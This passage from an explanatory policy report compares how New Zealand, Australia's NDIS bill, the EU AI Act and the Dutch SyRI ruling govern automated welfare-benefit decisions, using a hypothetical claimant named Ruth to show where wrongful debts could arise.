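New Zealand's child support system is the closest match to Ruth's case. Inland Revenue, the tax authority, collects child support and passes it on to parents. The New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2023) describes how the ministry's program matches these payments to people on benefits and counts the money as income over four or five weeks. The two agencies changed their agreement so the ministry could do this without the usual ten working days' notice.

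The risk of error is probably lower than for Ruth's wages, because Inland Revenue administers the payments it reports and doesn't depend on an employer's payroll software. Ruth should still get a warning, because without one she might not learn that Inland Revenue had credited a payment to the wrong parent until her benefit fell.

The ministry estimated that automating the handling of this one type of income saved it from hiring about 150 people. If the ministry applied the same method to employers' reports, the new law would apparently allow a program to count Ruth's £1,400 and reduce her benefit. The standard's accuracy check might reveal duplicate filings, but only if whoever designed the check had thought of them.

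### Australia's disability insurance bill

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support such as personal care and equipment. A 2026 government bill would let computer programs make some decisions under the scheme. The Australian Department of Health's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes the change in its summary as allowing automated decisions with "protections and requirements".

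Australia's dispute over scope resembles New Zealand's. The Australian Department of Health's fact sheet *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* mentions administrative tasks such as processing claims and payments. The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre in Sydney, objected in a submission to the Senate that the bill covered "evaluative administrative actions". According to FeedBagel's *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions*, a short summary of a press report, the bill's wording extends to exercising discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind.

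If that wording is accurate, the bill would allow what Germany's general law forbids. Judging whether a wheelchair is reasonable for someone's needs is very different from checking the date on an invoice. A program can produce an answer in either case, but the law would have to define what it means for a program to be "satisfied" of something. The majority in *Pintarich* doubted that a letter could be a decision if no official had reached a conclusion. Express permission for automated decisions would remove much of that doubt, along with one of the grounds for challenging the result.

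The institute also criticised what it called hidden limits on internal and external review. It wanted one law to regulate automation across government, and consistent rules for delegating decisions to computers. Separate provisions in each statute can give people different rights depending on which agency made the mistake.

The government agreed to a change that would require the head of the agency that runs the NDIS to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. A week is enough time to warn people, but hardly enough for anyone outside the agency to test a system. In its supplementary paper on the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), People with Disability Australia instead called for a ban on automated decisions.

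The Senate considered another set of amendments to the bill on 18 August 2026. The Australian Department of Health's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) describes these amendments, which include new measures against fraud by providers.

#### The promised national framework

iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General is developing a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies, one of five AI safety priorities announced in July 2026. The Royal Commission into Robodebt had recommended considering such a framework three years earlier, and the government had agreed to do so, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The July announcement set out aims but created no new legal duties. Meanwhile, the disability bill went ahead with its own rules.

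From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to explain in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their programs use and what kinds of significant decisions they make, according to Gliddon and Pollock (2026), in *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation*. The OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator, consulted on how to apply the duty in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026). Someone in Ruth's position could learn from the policy that a program uses tax records, but not that her own record was wrong.

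NDIS funding doesn't depend on a person's income, so Ruth's match wouldn't arise under the disability bill. It would fall under social security law, which already allows computer programs to make decisions. The Robodebt ruling in Deanna Amato's case might not protect her either. Her employer's filing is false, but it relates to the right month, so it is evidence of what she earned in March, unlike an averaged yearly total. A court could set the debt aside once Ruth disproved it, but the agency could argue that it had enough evidence when it acted. The American rule would protect her better because the agency would have to check whether she had received the money.

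### The EU's rules for high-risk AI

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess whether someone qualifies for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them.

A supplier must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers need to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and be able to reject a result or stop the system. The agency using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties address several obstacles that make a review a mere formality.

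They don't require anyone to investigate each case, though. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the Act generally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It has no equivalent rule for benefits. An agency could arrange good oversight of the system as a whole and still send Ruth a demand that no official had read. Article 22 of the GDPR would also apply, but it too allows automated decisions if a national law provides safeguards.

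The EU has postponed the duties for this category until 2 December 2027. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make some systems already in use comply.

#### Systems too simple to count as AI

The Act covers a system only if the system infers how to produce its output from the information it receives. The Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also exclude basic data processing that follows fixed instructions.

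Most of the systems that issued wrongful debts worked that way. The table gives estimates of how the definition would apply if an EU agency used these systems.

| System | How it worked | Would it count as AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaged income and applied a benefit formula | Probably not |
| MiDAS | Followed if-then rules chosen by the agency | Probably not |
| Program that issues Ruth's debt | Halves the difference between two earnings figures | Almost certainly not |
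| Australia's aged care algorithm | Applied fixed rules that its designers developed using assessment data | Unclear |
| Dutch childcare benefit model | Learned to score the risk of error or fraud | Yes |
| British model for benefit advances | Learned to estimate the probability of fraud | Yes |

The definition has some logic, because machine learning can hide errors that anyone could find in a written rule, and a law that covered every spreadsheet would be unworkable. But a simple subtraction can produce a wrong debt as easily as a sophisticated model can, and an agency might prefer the cruder system because it would bring fewer legal duties. The GDPR and the American law avoid this problem by covering both kinds of system.

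The boundary is also less clear than it appears in the table. People who write a rule after studying historical data have still defined it themselves. If software derives the rule from the data and people then stop it from changing, an agency would have a harder time arguing that people alone defined it. Australia's aged care algorithm is somewhere in between, since both experts and data from thousands of assessments shaped it.

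### When a system that only flags is unlawful

The law still applies to an agency that leaves every decision to an official. The Dutch government used System Risk Indication (SyRI) to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. The system combined records such as those on work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts, and compared them with a risk model. The first stage replaced people's names with codes. Analysts then examined the cases with a raised risk before the ministry reported anyone as worth investigating.

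Civil society groups, a trade union and two writers challenged the legislation behind SyRI, even though the system didn't issue debts or stop payments. The District Court of The Hague ruled in their favour in February 2020. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government could use new technology for it, but they held that the legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

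Secrecy was the central problem with SyRI. The government hadn't disclosed the risk model, the indicators or how the system weighed them, because it feared that people would adapt their behaviour. The judges therefore couldn't check whether the model worked or discriminated. They were particularly concerned because officials had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, where it could reinforce existing suspicions. People weren't automatically told that the system had produced a risk report about them, so they couldn't correct it.

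In SyRI, the court found that a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life, even though it did not decide their entitlement. A flag therefore raised a legal problem even without a finding that officials followed it. The court left open whether a report was an automated decision under Article 22. In SCHUFA, the score did count as a decision because of how heavily others relied on it.

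The ruling doesn't make every data match unlawful. If Ruth's agency compared two earnings figures under a published rule, told her about the difference and asked for her payslips, the court's objections mostly wouldn't apply. They would apply if the agency pooled her tax, housing and debt records, gave her a secret score and sent an investigator without telling her why. Even if the investigator cleared her, she couldn't find out what had made her look suspicious or stop it happening again the next year.
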